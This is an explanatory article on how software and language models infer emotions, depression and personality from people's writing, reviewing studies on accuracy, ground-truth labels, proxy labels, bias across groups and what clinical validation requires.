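# Inferring mental health or personality from text: accuracy, consent and the limits of emotion-tracking tools

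## What do emotion-tracking and language-analysis tools measure?

Emotion-tracking and language-analysis tools are software that estimates a person's emotions, mental health or personality from their writing, such as messages, social media posts, diary entries or job applications. Psychologists use them to study emotion where questionnaires would be slow or intrusive. Companies build them into customer-service dashboards, wellbeing apps and staff-management tools. The simplest output is an emotion label, a category such as "sad" assigned to a piece of text. Some products go further and make an individual prediction, which is a score or category for one identifiable person, such as "burnt out" for an employee. Others offer only aggregate analysis, which is a result for a whole group, such as an average or a trend.

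The software analyzes only the words, so the meaning of its output depends on what its makers compared those words with. That may be a psychologist's word list, readers' opinions, the writer's own account of a feeling or a clinician's diagnosis.

### Three ways to analyse one message

An invented text message, "Fine. I'll do it again tonight," could come from a nurse giving in to another night shift or a runner pleased with a new routine.

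Word counting is the oldest method still in wide use, and its best-known program is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). The current version has over 100 dictionaries, each listing the words, word stems and emoticons for one category, such as anger or affiliation. The program calculates the percentage of a text's words that fall into each category. The invented message has six words, so if the dictionaries list "fine" as a positive word and "I'll" as a first-person pronoun, each of those categories would score 16.7 percent. Anger and sadness would score zero, and the nurse's resignation would register as mildly cheerful.

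LIWC's *How It Works* describes the program as a "relatively crude instrument" that, for example, counts "mad" as an anger word even in "he's mad for her". It argues that a happy writer will tend to use several positive words and few angry ones, so the errors shrink as the text gets longer. It advises some scepticism towards any text of fewer than 25 to 50 words, which covers most chat messages. More elaborate dictionaries give "furious" a higher anger score than "annoyed", or adjust for qualifiers such as "hardly". But *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* (Munin, Ong and colleagues, 2025) compared five dictionaries and found that the choice made little difference.

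A classifier learns from examples instead of a fixed list. People label many texts, and training adjusts the program until its outputs match their labels as closely as possible. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes such a collection of nearly 100,000 snippets in 28 languages. Annotators ticked every emotion they saw in a snippet and rated its intensity from 0 to 3. An emotion counted as present if at least two annotators had chosen it and the average rating was above 0.5. Suppose two of five annotators see anger in the invented message, rating it 2 and 1, and the other three see none. The average is 0.6, so the message is labelled angry, although most of its readers saw no anger. A classifier trained on such data gives a new message a score for each emotion, such as 0.6 for anger and 0.4 for sadness.

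A user can ask a large language model directly how a writer feels. In *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees*, Hayashi, Ito and colleagues (2026) gave a model the daily reports of staff at a Japanese electronics company and asked it to estimate the writer's happiness from 0 to 10, returning only an integer. For the invented message, the answer might be 3. The instructions did not allow the model to reply "impossible to tell" or give reasons. Muhammad and colleagues found that the accuracy of language models on their English texts depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

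### Five claims that products run together

A dashboard that shows "low mood" beside an employee's name could be making any of several claims. They differ in the evidence they need.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The text sounds sad | Agreement among readers about how the words come across |
| The writer feels sad now | The writer's own report, made at about the same time |
| The writer has been low for weeks | Repeated reports over those weeks, set against the writer's usual level |
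| The writer has a depressive disorder | A clinical assessment of symptoms, impairment and other possible causes |
| The writer is a neurotic person | A validated personality questionnaire, and a pattern that holds across situations and over time |

A sad-sounding text may be a joke, a quotation or a complaint made for effect, so establishing what the writer felt requires the writer's own account. Establishing that a feeling is part of a lasting mood requires observation over time and a baseline for that writer, because some people write gloomily all year round. Major depressive disorder involves more than prolonged sadness. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual requires at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, together with distress or impairment, and the clinician has to consider other explanations such as a physical illness, a drug or bipolar disorder.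 Loss of interest can count in place of low mood, so a person can meet the criteria without feeling sad.

Neuroticism is a lasting tendency to feel worry, sadness and irritation more readily than other people do. It is one of the traits in the Big Five, the standard model of personality, along with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. Someone low in neuroticism can still have a terrible month, and messages from that month would mislead anyone who used them to judge the person's character.

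Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after. A score that tracks how gloomy posts sound may be a valid measure of their tone, but calling it a depression score does not make it a valid measure of depression.

### Whose judgement is in the label?

Ground truth is the measurement that developers train a model on and test it against. Hayashi and colleagues used each employee's own answer to the question "Were you happy today?" Most emotion datasets use the opinions of strangers. Muhammad and colleagues define their target as perceived emotion, meaning what most people think the speaker might have felt. *Empaths at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), which describes an entry in a competition on the same task, states that the speaker's true emotions are not the target. A classifier trained on these labels can support claims only about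 how a text reads, however accurate it becomes. Some newer datasets use writers' ratings of their own feelings. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) reports on a competition built from essays by US service-industry workers, who rated their feelings alongside each text over several years.

Readers' judgments of the emotions in a text can differ widely from the writer's own. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in their own posts using 28 categories. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. The researchers measured agreement with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of chosen labels that matched the writer's with the share of the writer's labels that were chosen. Annotators who differed from the writer in at least two of age group,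 gender and race scored 0.28, those who matched on all three scored 0.32, and the language models scored 0.40. Posts that contained words such as "happy" or "thank you" were easy to label. Harder cases included "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which its writer had labelled with love, excitement and optimism, and posts full of emotional language that their writers had labelled neutral.

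Those scores make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, since with 28 categories a reader who picks "joy" where the writer picked "excitement" gets no credit. But they also miss part of the problem, because the writers labeled what their posts expressed, up to a year after writing them, rather than what they had felt at the time. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found similarly poor agreement in staged customer-service chats, about 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some participants reported annoyance where the annotators read the message as neutral.

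### Do emotion words track felt emotion?

Researchers usually express the match between a text score and a self-report as a correlation, r, which measures the strength of a linear relation on a scale from -1 to 1. If a diarist's text scores rise and fall exactly in step with the diarist's own ratings, r is 1, and if the two have no linear relation, r is 0. Squaring r gives the share of variation explained, so at an r of 0.3 the text scores account for 9 percent of the variation in the ratings.

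*Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the emotion words in people's Facebook posts track how they feel. In four studies, young adults reported their feelings at intervals through the day, and the researchers counted the emotion words in their posts. Neither measure predicted the other. In simulations with increasingly large numbers of observations, significant relations did appear, but in three of six models they ran in the wrong direction. Human judges' ratings of how emotional the same posts were did consistently predict how the writers felt, so the posts contained some information about feeling that the word counts did not capture.

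Other studies report better results for word lists, and the difference seems to depend on what people were doing when they wrote or spoke. *The words of our inner worlds* found that LIWC scores tracked self-rated feeling when people described their dreams and wandering thoughts. Munin and colleagues found correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 in stories that people told to a camera about the best and worst events of their lives. In written accounts of having rejected someone, the correlations fell to 0.07 to 0.20, and in half-hour conversations between strangers no relation held up across both samples. People who have been asked about an emotional event tend to put the emotion into words, while people posting, chatting or answering a colleague have other aims.

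Language models estimate feelings better than word lists do, at least when the writer is trying to be understood. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 people described everyday events to a support app for two weeks and rated their own feelings before seeing the app's estimate. For valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was, a word list's estimates correlated with these ratings at r = 0.318 and a language model's at 0.640. Prompting the model to consider the writer's goals and expectations raised this to 0.669, or about 45 percent of the variation. For arousal, meaning how calm or worked up the person was, the same prompt reached only 0.236. One participant said, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." Another began to soften her wording to stop the app from exaggerating her emotions, so the tool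 was changing the text it measured. The study also excluded anyone in psychological or psychiatric treatment, so it supports claims about momentary feelings but not about illness.

These averages hide large differences between writers. Among the 11 employees in Hayashi and colleagues' test group, correlations ranged from about zero to 0.81. One employee with a correlation near zero often used the phrase "A nice day that..." in the reports. Another rated every day an 8, though the estimates from the text varied. A whole group's writing can also change without a matching change in mood. In a small trial of a mindfulness chatbot, *GenAI-DBT* (2026) found that users' writing grew more positive than that of people using a general chatbot, but the two groups' own mood ratings did not differ significantly.

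### Scoring a yes-or-no claim

Researchers use a different set of measures to grade predictions about yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone has a depressive disorder. Suppose a model gives risk scores to five people, and clinical interviews, which serve as ground truth, find that two of them are depressed. Those two scored 0.9 and 0.4, and the other three scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case. There are six possible pairs of one depressed and one non-depressed person, and the depressed person has the higher score in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5.

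Whom the tool flags depends on a cut-off, which the AUC does not specify. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. With a cut-off of 0.7, the model flags only the person at 0.9. It finds one of the two depressed people, a sensitivity of 50 percent, and raises no false alarms, a specificity of 100 percent. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 flags both depressed people but also the healthy person at 0.6, so sensitivity rises to 100 percent and specificity drops to 67 percent. The AUC is 0.83 at both cut-offs, so a vendor who quotes only the AUC has not told the buyer how many people the product will miss or wrongly flag.

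### From word lists to general-purpose models

Programs that sort words into categories date from the 1960s. One of them, LIWC, grew out of experiments in the 1980s in which the psychologist James Pennebaker asked people to write about a traumatic or stressful experience for 15 minutes a day over several days. Their health improved, and researchers wanted to know whether anything in the writing could explain it. LIWC was therefore made to analyze essays that study volunteers had written about their feelings.

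Social media gave researchers far more text, from people who were not writing for psychologists. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that the pages a person had "liked" on Facebook could predict political views, sexual orientation and, less accurately, personality. *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*, a 2024 review by Owen, Lynham and colleagues, includes two 2013 studies of depression on Twitter. One examined the posts of 476 users in the year before a diagnosis of depression, to try to predict the illness in individuals. The other used a smaller group to build an index of depression for whole populations.

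Recruiting and questioning participants is slow, so from 2014 researchers increasingly used public posts such as "I was diagnosed with depression" as a proxy label, a convenient substitute for ground truth. By 2018 one dataset built this way included nearly 50,000 Reddit users who reported diagnoses across nine conditions, but no clinician had confirmed those diagnoses for the researchers.

According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers next began using pretrained models such as BERT in 2020, adapting them to one task by further training on labelled examples. General-purpose language models followed from 2023. They need no labelled examples, so a manager can paste in a single message, ask for a mood, a personality type or a diagnosis, and probably get an answer that nobody has checked against any ground truth. The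 survey concludes that such models can be useful aids under controlled conditions but cannot yet replace validated tests or clinical judgement where the stakes are high.

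## How well does a person's writing predict their mental health?

A person's writing gives some indication of their mental health, but usually not enough to identify reliably who is unwell, as judged by questionnaires or medical records. Accuracy is much higher when the person was answering questions about their symptoms, or when researchers used the same text that the software analysed to decide who was unwell.

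### Instagram messages from 80 adolescents

*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models could infer from private messages. Eighty adolescents donated their Instagram archives, which held about 2.4 million messages, and completed eight questionnaires about the past month. All had agreed to take part, with a parent's or guardian's consent if they were under 18. The researchers then had ten open-weight models estimate each participant's scores. Anyone can download and run such models, so the researchers could keep the messages on their own secure computers.

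The models used only the 30 days of messages that matched the questionnaires. In the most successful method, a model first rewrote each question as something people might type in a chat, so a question about sleep became a message about still being awake at a certain hour. Software then retrieved up to 24 matching passages per questionnaire, and the model estimated the score from them. The correlations below are between these estimates and the adolescents' own answers.

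| What the questionnaire asks about | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|
| Talking online about mental health, self-harm or suicide | 0.38 |
| Discrimination on social media | 0.31 |
| Being blocked, insulted, excluded or similar | 0.27 |
| Sleep disturbed by social media | 0.05 |
| Sense of belonging | 0.05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | -0.14 |
| Support from friends | -0.22 |
| Problematic internet use | -0.23 |

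Insults, exclusion and conversations about self-harm happen in the messages themselves, so a model can find them. Even for these, a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in scores. Scores on the five questionnaires at the bottom of the table depend more on how the adolescents experienced their friendships, sleep and time online. Having the models summarise whole conversations did no better on those five, with correlations from -0.13 to 0.06.

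The researchers also read 204 of the models' written explanations to see where the estimates went wrong. In one case, friends had listened to a participant's worries and offered practical help. The model estimated a support score of 3.8, but the participant had reported 0. Another model classed several supportive exchanges as casual and estimated 0 for someone who had reported 3.2. A third treated affectionate emojis and shared activities as proof of belonging and gave the maximum score of 7 to a participant who had reported 2. Models also gave low scores because the messages lacked relevant evidence. One found no message that linked social media to anxiety, and so estimated 0 for a participant whose score for problematic use was 3.33.

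Ding and colleagues suggest that a person who receives many supportive messages may need more help, which would explain the negative correlation for support. But with about 80 people, a correlation of -0.22 is hard to distinguish from zero, and an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.5. The questionnaires also do not fully separate visible events from private feelings. The support questionnaire covers help that friends gave, which is partly visible, and the discrimination questionnaire measures discrimination as the adolescent perceived it.

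A model can also attribute events in the messages to the wrong person. One model found several references to suicidal thoughts, combined the participant's messages with friends' disclosures, and estimated 3.5, although the participant had reported no such conversations. Participants had written only about a third of the messages in their archives, so a tool that analyses someone's chats mostly analyses other people's words.

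### Close scores that fail to tell people apart

Ding's models look far better when graded by how far their estimates fall from the true scores. On a scale where 100 percent is an exact match and 0 percent is the largest possible error, their estimates for the questionnaire on comparing oneself with others averaged 83 percent, even though the correlation for that questionnaire was -0.14.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose five people score 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a model estimates 3.2, 3.1, 3, 2.9 and 2.8. Its average error is 0.72 points, or 18 percent of the scale's four-point range, so its closeness is 82 percent. But it ranks the five people in reverse order. A model can come close to most people by giving everyone a score near the average, and Ding's models did something like this. Their estimates for social comparison varied less than half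 as much as the real scores. Such estimates would not help a school counsellor decide which pupils to contact.

The results do not establish how well a tool might do elsewhere. The sample was small and deliberately included many adolescents at high risk of suicide. None of the eight questionnaires measured depression itself. The models could not interpret photos or videos, and the researchers could not use the leading closed models, which run on their developers' servers, because the messages had to stay private.

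*Words Are the Voice of the Mind* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, could estimate people's answers to a depression questionnaire from their social media histories. Newer models have since replaced both. With the researchers' own search method, the estimated total scores were 81 to 84 percent close to the actual totals. The models put only 36 to 52 percent of users in the right one of four severity bands, from minimal to severe. A much smaller open model came just as close to the total scores, so using a more powerful model was not enough to make the estimates reliable.

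### Facebook posts and medical records

The best-known favourable result comes from an older study that used a simpler method. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018) recruited patients at an urban emergency department who agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records. They compared each of 114 patients who had a recorded diagnosis of depression with five patients who had none, for a final sample of 683. For each group of six, they used only posts from before the diagnosis date. They trained the model on the frequency of words, two-word phrases and 200 topics (clusters of words that tend to occur together).

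"Facebook language predicts depression in medical records" (2018) used patients' Facebook posts to predict which of them would later be diagnosed with depression. The predictions had an AUC of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.57 for predictions from age, sex and race alone. Among patients who had posted enough throughout, the AUC was 0.72 using posts from the six months just before the diagnosis and 0.62 using posts from nine to three months before. Patients who were later diagnosed wrote more about tears, loneliness, pain and hospitals, and used "I" and "me" more often.

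Eichstaedt and colleagues concluded that the model predicted depression diagnoses in medical records about as accurately as screening questionnaires do. The questionnaire figures came from a different study, of older adults, and medical records are an imperfect guide to who has depression. A diagnosis code can reflect a patient's own account of a past illness, without any clinical assessment or current symptoms. Depression also often goes undiagnosed, so some of the comparison patients may have had it, which would make the model look less accurate than it was. But the researchers excluded comparison patients who had related diagnoses or took antidepressants, which made the two groups easier to tell apart than depressed and non-depressed patients would be in a clinic.

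Other work with medical records also suggests that posts contain information about health. *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* reports that the Facebook language of 999 consenting patients improved on predictions from demographic details for 18 of 21 groups of conditions, including diabetes, depression, anxiety and psychosis. In Brookings' *How to responsibly predict depression diagnoses using social media*, Eichstaedt argued for using such models with patients' consent, alongside questionnaires and clinicians. A model with an AUC of about 0.7 might help decide whom to offer a questionnaire, but it is far too inaccurate to replace one.

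### The same words for different conditions

A tool for detecting depression should be able to distinguish it from other problems. Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, tested whether a model could do this, using data from 1,006 Twitter users who shared a year of activity and completed questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health. The researchers used LIWC to count words by category in the users' text. They trained a model on 70 percent of the users to predict depression scores from these counts, then tested it on the other 30 percent.

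The model's estimates correlated with depression scores at r = 0.16, which accounts for 2.5 percent of the variation. They correlated equally strongly with social anxiety (0.16) and slightly more strongly with schizotypy (0.19), a tendency towards unusual beliefs and perceptions, and generalised anxiety (0.21). The correlations were lower for eating disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder (both 0.12) and close to zero for alcohol abuse (0.04).

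Some of this overlap comes from the conditions themselves. People with one disorder often have another, and scores on all nine of Kelley's questionnaires rose and fell together. But the text also added little to what age and gender could predict. A model given age, gender and word counts reached an r of 0.22, compared with 0.20 when the word counts were scrambled. *Head versus heart*, which analysed Facebook posts with a language model, found a larger gain. Age and gender predicted depression at r = 0.25, and adding the posts raised this to 0.32.

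The language associated with different psychiatric disorders overlaps even when the diagnoses are clinically confirmed. In *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images*, models distinguished people with schizophrenia-spectrum or mood disorders from healthy volunteers using Facebook activity from more than a year before the patients' first psychiatric admission. This is encouraging for early detection, but both patient groups differed from the volunteers in the same kinds of words, including swear words and words about anger and negative emotion. Such words may suggest that something is wrong without showing which disorder a person has, and the right treatment depends on the diagnosis.

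### When the label comes from the same text

Kelley and colleagues also showed how easily a study can make a weak method look strong. In one analysis, they counted users as depressed if their tweets contained keywords related to depression, regardless of their questionnaire answers. They trained and tested a model on these labels, and did the same with labels from the depression questionnaire.

| Source of the label | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
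|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords in the tweets | 0.83 | 77% | 89% |
| Depression questionnaire | about 0.57 | 52% | 63% |

The model used word counts from the tweets to predict labels based on keywords in those same tweets. Someone who tweets about depression will probably also use more words about sadness and illness, so the model only had to recognise people who write about the subject. A depressed person who never mentions it counts as healthy under this label, although a screening tool is supposed to find such people. Users who wrote the keywords did report more severe symptoms on average, but an AUC of 0.83 greatly overstated how well the model could identify people with those symptoms. Other proxy labels carry the same risk of overstating accuracy.

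Expert labels can also measure something narrower than the writer's mental health. In *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums*, Aladağ, Özgür and colleagues (2026) had two psychiatrists label Reddit posts for signs of narcissistic personality disorder. The best models reached an F1 of 0.90, but the psychiatrists judged only the posts and never examined the people who wrote them.

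### Do the markers work for everyone?

Frequent use of "I", "me" and "my" is one of the most widely reported signs of depression in text, though a meta-analysis cited by Eichstaedt and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether this link holds for both Black and White Americans. They recruited 868 Facebook users, half Black and half White, with similar ages and genders in the two groups. All completed the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question survey of depression symptoms over the past two weeks.

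Among White participants, but not Black participants, those with more severe depression used "I" more often and posted more about worthlessness, self-criticism or feeling like an outsider. A model trained on White participants' posts predicted the depression scores of other White participants at r = 0.39 and those of Black participants at 0.13. A model trained only on Black participants' posts also reached just 0.13 for Black participants and did better on White participants, at 0.20, which suggests that unrepresentative training data does not explain the gap.

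Rai and colleagues considered that depression might not show in Black people's language at all, or might show in markers they had not examined, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objected that Facebook is a public setting, where people who face racism may have more reason to hide mental illness. He expected private messages or therapy conversations to be more revealing. He also pointed out that the study used BERT, an older language model trained on books and Wikipedia, and that newer models may work better on Black people's writing. BERT's training cannot explain the whole gap, because Rai's word and topic counts, which did not depend on BERT, also showed it. The privacy argument remains plausible, but the study could not test it.

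Eichstaedt's results complicate this, because 70 percent of those patients were Black and the model still reached an AUC of 0.69. That study used diagnoses from hospital records, while the other used symptoms reported in an online survey, and the two groups may differ in how ill they are and how openly they write about it. In any case, a tool can be accurate on average and still barely work for one group.

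Comparing people with their own earlier writing avoids some of these differences. In *Detecting relapse in youth with psychotic disorders*, Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues (2019) collected Facebook posts from 51 young patients who had been in hospital with a relapse. In the month before a relapse, patients swore more, wrote more about anger and death, and wrote less about work, friends and health than in their healthier months. A model trained on the healthier months to detect unusual ones flagged 71 percent of the months before a relapse, but also 62 percent of the healthier months, so a flag was weak evidence that a relapse was coming.

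Some of those false alarms may have reflected real illness. The researchers found medical information for 20 of the 45 healthy months that the model had wrongly flagged, and in 18 of those 20 the patient had psychotic symptoms that had not led to a hospital stay. However, they checked only the model's errors, so symptoms may have been just as common in the healthy months it did not flag.

### Language models and clinical interviews

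Newer studies often give language models interview transcripts instead of posts, and some report much higher accuracy. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) argue in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* that many of these results are less impressive than they look. In what they call a mirror evaluation, an interviewer asks about each symptom of depression and scores the answers, and a model then predicts the score from those same answers. If a patient says "yes, nearly every day" when asked about feeling hopeless, the model can predict the score for that symptom just by understanding the reply.

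Li and colleagues recruited 110 people at a university. Each gave a life-history interview, about subjects such as work, relationships and health, and then a structured interview about symptoms of depression. Language models estimated the depression score from each transcript. Estimates from the symptom interviews were nearly perfect, and more accurate than those from the life-history interviews. But both sets of estimates correlated at about 0.54 with the participants' own answers to the PHQ-9, a separate depression questionnaire.

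A correlation of 0.54 is high for psychology, and it suggests that a model can learn something about depression from a conversation not organised around symptoms. The correlation still leaves about 70 percent of the variation unexplained. The life-history interview also included questions about sleep, eating and mental health, which made it much more revealing than everyday chat.

Mirror evaluations show that a model can act as a second rater. *The MADRS Pipeline* (2026) describes a system for this purpose in clinical trials of depression treatments. The system transcribes the interview, divides the transcript by symptom and suggests a severity score for each, to support the clinician's rating. The patient has already described the symptoms to a professional, so the software does not have to infer illness from unrelated text.

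Even with a good interview, different models can give opposite results for the same person. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring methods to make 880 versions of a depression rater. Lin ran each version on the same 189 interviews and compared the ratings with the PHQ-8, an eight-question version of the PHQ-9. The median AUC was 0.75, which many researchers would call acceptable. But two randomly chosen versions with an AUC of at least 0.70 disagreed about whether to flag a person in 40 percent of cases, and none of the 189 people received the same result from all 880 versions.

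Most of the disagreement arose because some versions gave higher scores to everyone. The typical versions of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had almost the same AUC, 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people like those in the study, 30 would have a PHQ-8 score high enough to suggest depression. Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30. Mistral would flag 80 and miss only one, but 51 of those flagged would have scores below the threshold. Details with no clinical meaning also affected the results. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged typically changed by 21 percentage points.

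Lin partly corrected the problem with local data, using questionnaire scores from 40 participants to adjust each version's cut-off. Accuracy for the remaining participants rose from 61 to 75 percent, and disagreement fell from 40 to 20 percent. But a program that flagged nobody would have been about 70 percent accurate, since only 30 percent of participants scored above the threshold.

The ratings also did little to separate depression from post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Only 4 percent of the versions tracked depression scores significantly more closely than PTSD scores. But the two sets of scores were so strongly correlated in this group (0.84) that the test could not show whether the models would confuse the conditions in other groups.

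### Why the results differ

The correlation between text and depression scores tends to fall as the text becomes a less direct answer to questions about depression. In the table below, the life-history result is from Li and colleagues' experiment and the Twitter result is from Kelley and colleagues. The other three are from earlier studies cited by Li and colleagues.

| Text | People | Correlation with a depression score |
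|---|---|---|
| Answers to a depression questionnaire's own questions | 393 | 0.73 |
| Accounts of recent depression, written on request | 963 | 0.70 |
| Life-history interviews | 110 | 0.54 |
| Facebook posts | 348 | 0.37 |
| Twitter activity | 1,006 | 0.16 |

The comparison is rough, because the studies also used different software and recruited different people. Kelley and colleagues relied on word counts, for instance, and a modern language model might have done better with the same tweets. But prompting matters. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* draws the same distinction between unprompted social media posts and answers to a question about how someone has been feeling. Employers and app developers should not expect a correlation of 0.7 found with prompted answers to hold for work emails.

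The topic of a text can matter even when a researcher requested the text. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* examined young adults' stories about their own lives and found signs of depressive symptoms in the language of negative stories but not positive ones. So a person could seem depressed or well depending on which memory they chose to describe.

Longer samples help to a point. When Kelley and colleagues raised the minimum from 43 words per user to 500, the share of variation explained rose from 1.0 to 3.4 percent, though it fluctuated in between. Eichstaedt and colleagues required at least 500 words, and their patients with depression had written nearly 20,000 words on average, which may partly explain their better result. But extra text helps only if it contains relevant evidence. When Ding and colleagues improved the search for messages about support, the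 estimates of support scores became slightly less accurate.

What a good result means also depends on the ground truth. A questionnaire records how someone says they have felt over a short period, a diagnosis code records what a hospital wrote down, and a structured interview records a trained person's judgement of specific symptoms. Timing can also weaken the match. Kelley and colleagues compared a year of tweets with questionnaires that participants completed once, so a user who had recovered by then could still have months of gloomy posts. The strongest test would pair everyday writing with a clinician's assessment made at about the same time, but such data are scarce. *DepressLLM* (2025), which describes a model trained on patients' narratives, identifies the lack of clinically validated diagnostic datasets as a limit on the whole field.

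## What does clinical validation require, and what goes wrong without it?

Suppose someone writes to a friend, "I haven't slept properly in weeks and I can't see the point any more." A text model can recognise two possible symptoms of depression in that sentence. A clinician would ask when they started, whether they last most of the day, and whether the person is still working, eating and looking after the children. A new baby, heavy drinking or an underactive thyroid could each partly explain the symptoms. The clinician would also ask about past spells of little sleep and unusual energy, which may point to bipolar disorder, because an antidepressant taken alone can trigger mania in some people with that condition. The clinician can also ask whether "the point" refers to life or to something narrower, such as a job application.

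A chatbot can also ask follow-up questions, but it is then conducting an interview, and the person can correct it. Software that reads old messages has to infer the answers. Clinical validation measures how often those inferences are correct by testing the software against accepted clinical assessment, in the people and setting where it will be used.

### Deciding who is ill

Developers first need to define the condition they want to detect. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 studies published between 2013 and 2018. None of the studies of anxiety defined it, although the word can mean a group of disorders, a symptom of other disorders or a passing feeling.

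Even people with the same official diagnosis can differ greatly. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, point out that two patients with major depressive disorder can have no symptoms in common. Each must meet at least five of the same nine criteria, but several criteria combine opposites, such as sleeping too little or too much. Many people also move above and below the diagnostic threshold from week to week. Shani and Stade therefore recommend predicting severity on a scale instead of sorting people into "depressed" and "not depressed".

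The next step is to establish who has the condition without relying on the text the model will analyse. The usual gold standard is an interview in which a clinician works through the diagnostic criteria. Shani and Stade accept a well-tested questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 as an alternative, though some people lack insight into their own state or tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content. A post that says "I have depression" is weaker evidence, since people's reports of a past diagnosis agree only modestly with diagnostic interviews.

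Most of the 75 studies used more convenient labels. Twenty-five relied on signs of affiliation, such as joining a mental health forum or following a related account, 17 on people's own statements that they were ill, and 10 on keyword searches. Fourteen used screening questionnaires, and only one, by Eichstaedt and colleagues, used diagnostic codes from medical records. Some studies combined methods, but 33 accepted their first set of labels without checking them. Researchers also rarely reported sensitivity or specificity.

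### Testing proxy labels on real patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested how well models trained on labels drawn from Twitter activity perform on patients. They built three models to recognise people with schizophrenia from their Twitter posts. For the first, they counted everyone who followed a schizophrenia support organisation as having the illness. For the second, they used people who had posted that they had a diagnosis. For the third, two psychiatrists read such posts, along with the ten posts before and after each, and kept only the people whose accounts seemed genuine. The healthy comparison group for each model was Twitter users with similar levels of activity.

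The researchers trained a fourth model on the social media archives of patients with a clinical diagnosis and of healthy volunteers. They then tested all four models on 20 other patients and 9 other volunteers.

| Label used in training | AUC on the model's own kind of data | AUC on patients and volunteers | Patients found, of 20 | Volunteers wrongly flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
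| Posted about having a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Posted about a diagnosis, checked by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The model with the best result on its own data did worst on patients. Its AUC was 0.20, where guessing would give 0.50, which means it usually ranked a healthy volunteer as more likely to be ill than a patient.

Followers of a support organisation include relatives, charity workers and clinicians, so the first model had learned the vocabulary of people who discuss mental health in public, such as "stigma" and "illness". It wrongly flagged a healthy volunteer who had joked that they must be mentally ill to use a phone in day mode. The third model missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies. Kelley and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared keyword and questionnaire labels for depression.

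The size of the drop is uncertain because a different result for one volunteer would change the specificity by 11 percentage points. The three proxy models were also trained on public Twitter accounts, while 99 percent of the posts by patients and volunteers came from Facebook, and most of the patients' accounts were private. The fourth model was trained on data from the same platform and health system as the test data. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the failure came from the labels alone. But a company that trains a model on public posts and sells it to analyse private messages creates the same combination of problems.

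### Testing in the intended setting

A model meant for family doctors' patients needs to be tested on such patients, excluding any whose data was used to train it. Such tests are rare. Arias de la Torre, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, reviewed ten studies of depression screening, some of which analysed speech as well as text. In most of the studies, researchers tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. Half of the studies used the same small collection of American research interviews.

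Testing a classifier only on text from the same source as its training data can miss errors it makes on other text. In *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026), one classifier had an F1 score of about 0.9 on sentences like those it was trained on, but on ordinary tweets it gave confident scores for depressive symptoms to banter about sport. Every training sentence had contained a symptom, so the classifier had not learned to recognise text without symptoms.

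The choice of comparison group can also make a test too easy. *Introducing ELLIPS* (Rocca, Pistilli and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which models distinguished people with one clear diagnosis from people without psychiatric symptoms, with F1 scores of up to 0.9. When the models had to choose between several diagnoses with overlapping symptoms, the scores were no higher than 0.5. Clinicians face the harder task, because the people who come to a clinic usually have symptoms of some kind.

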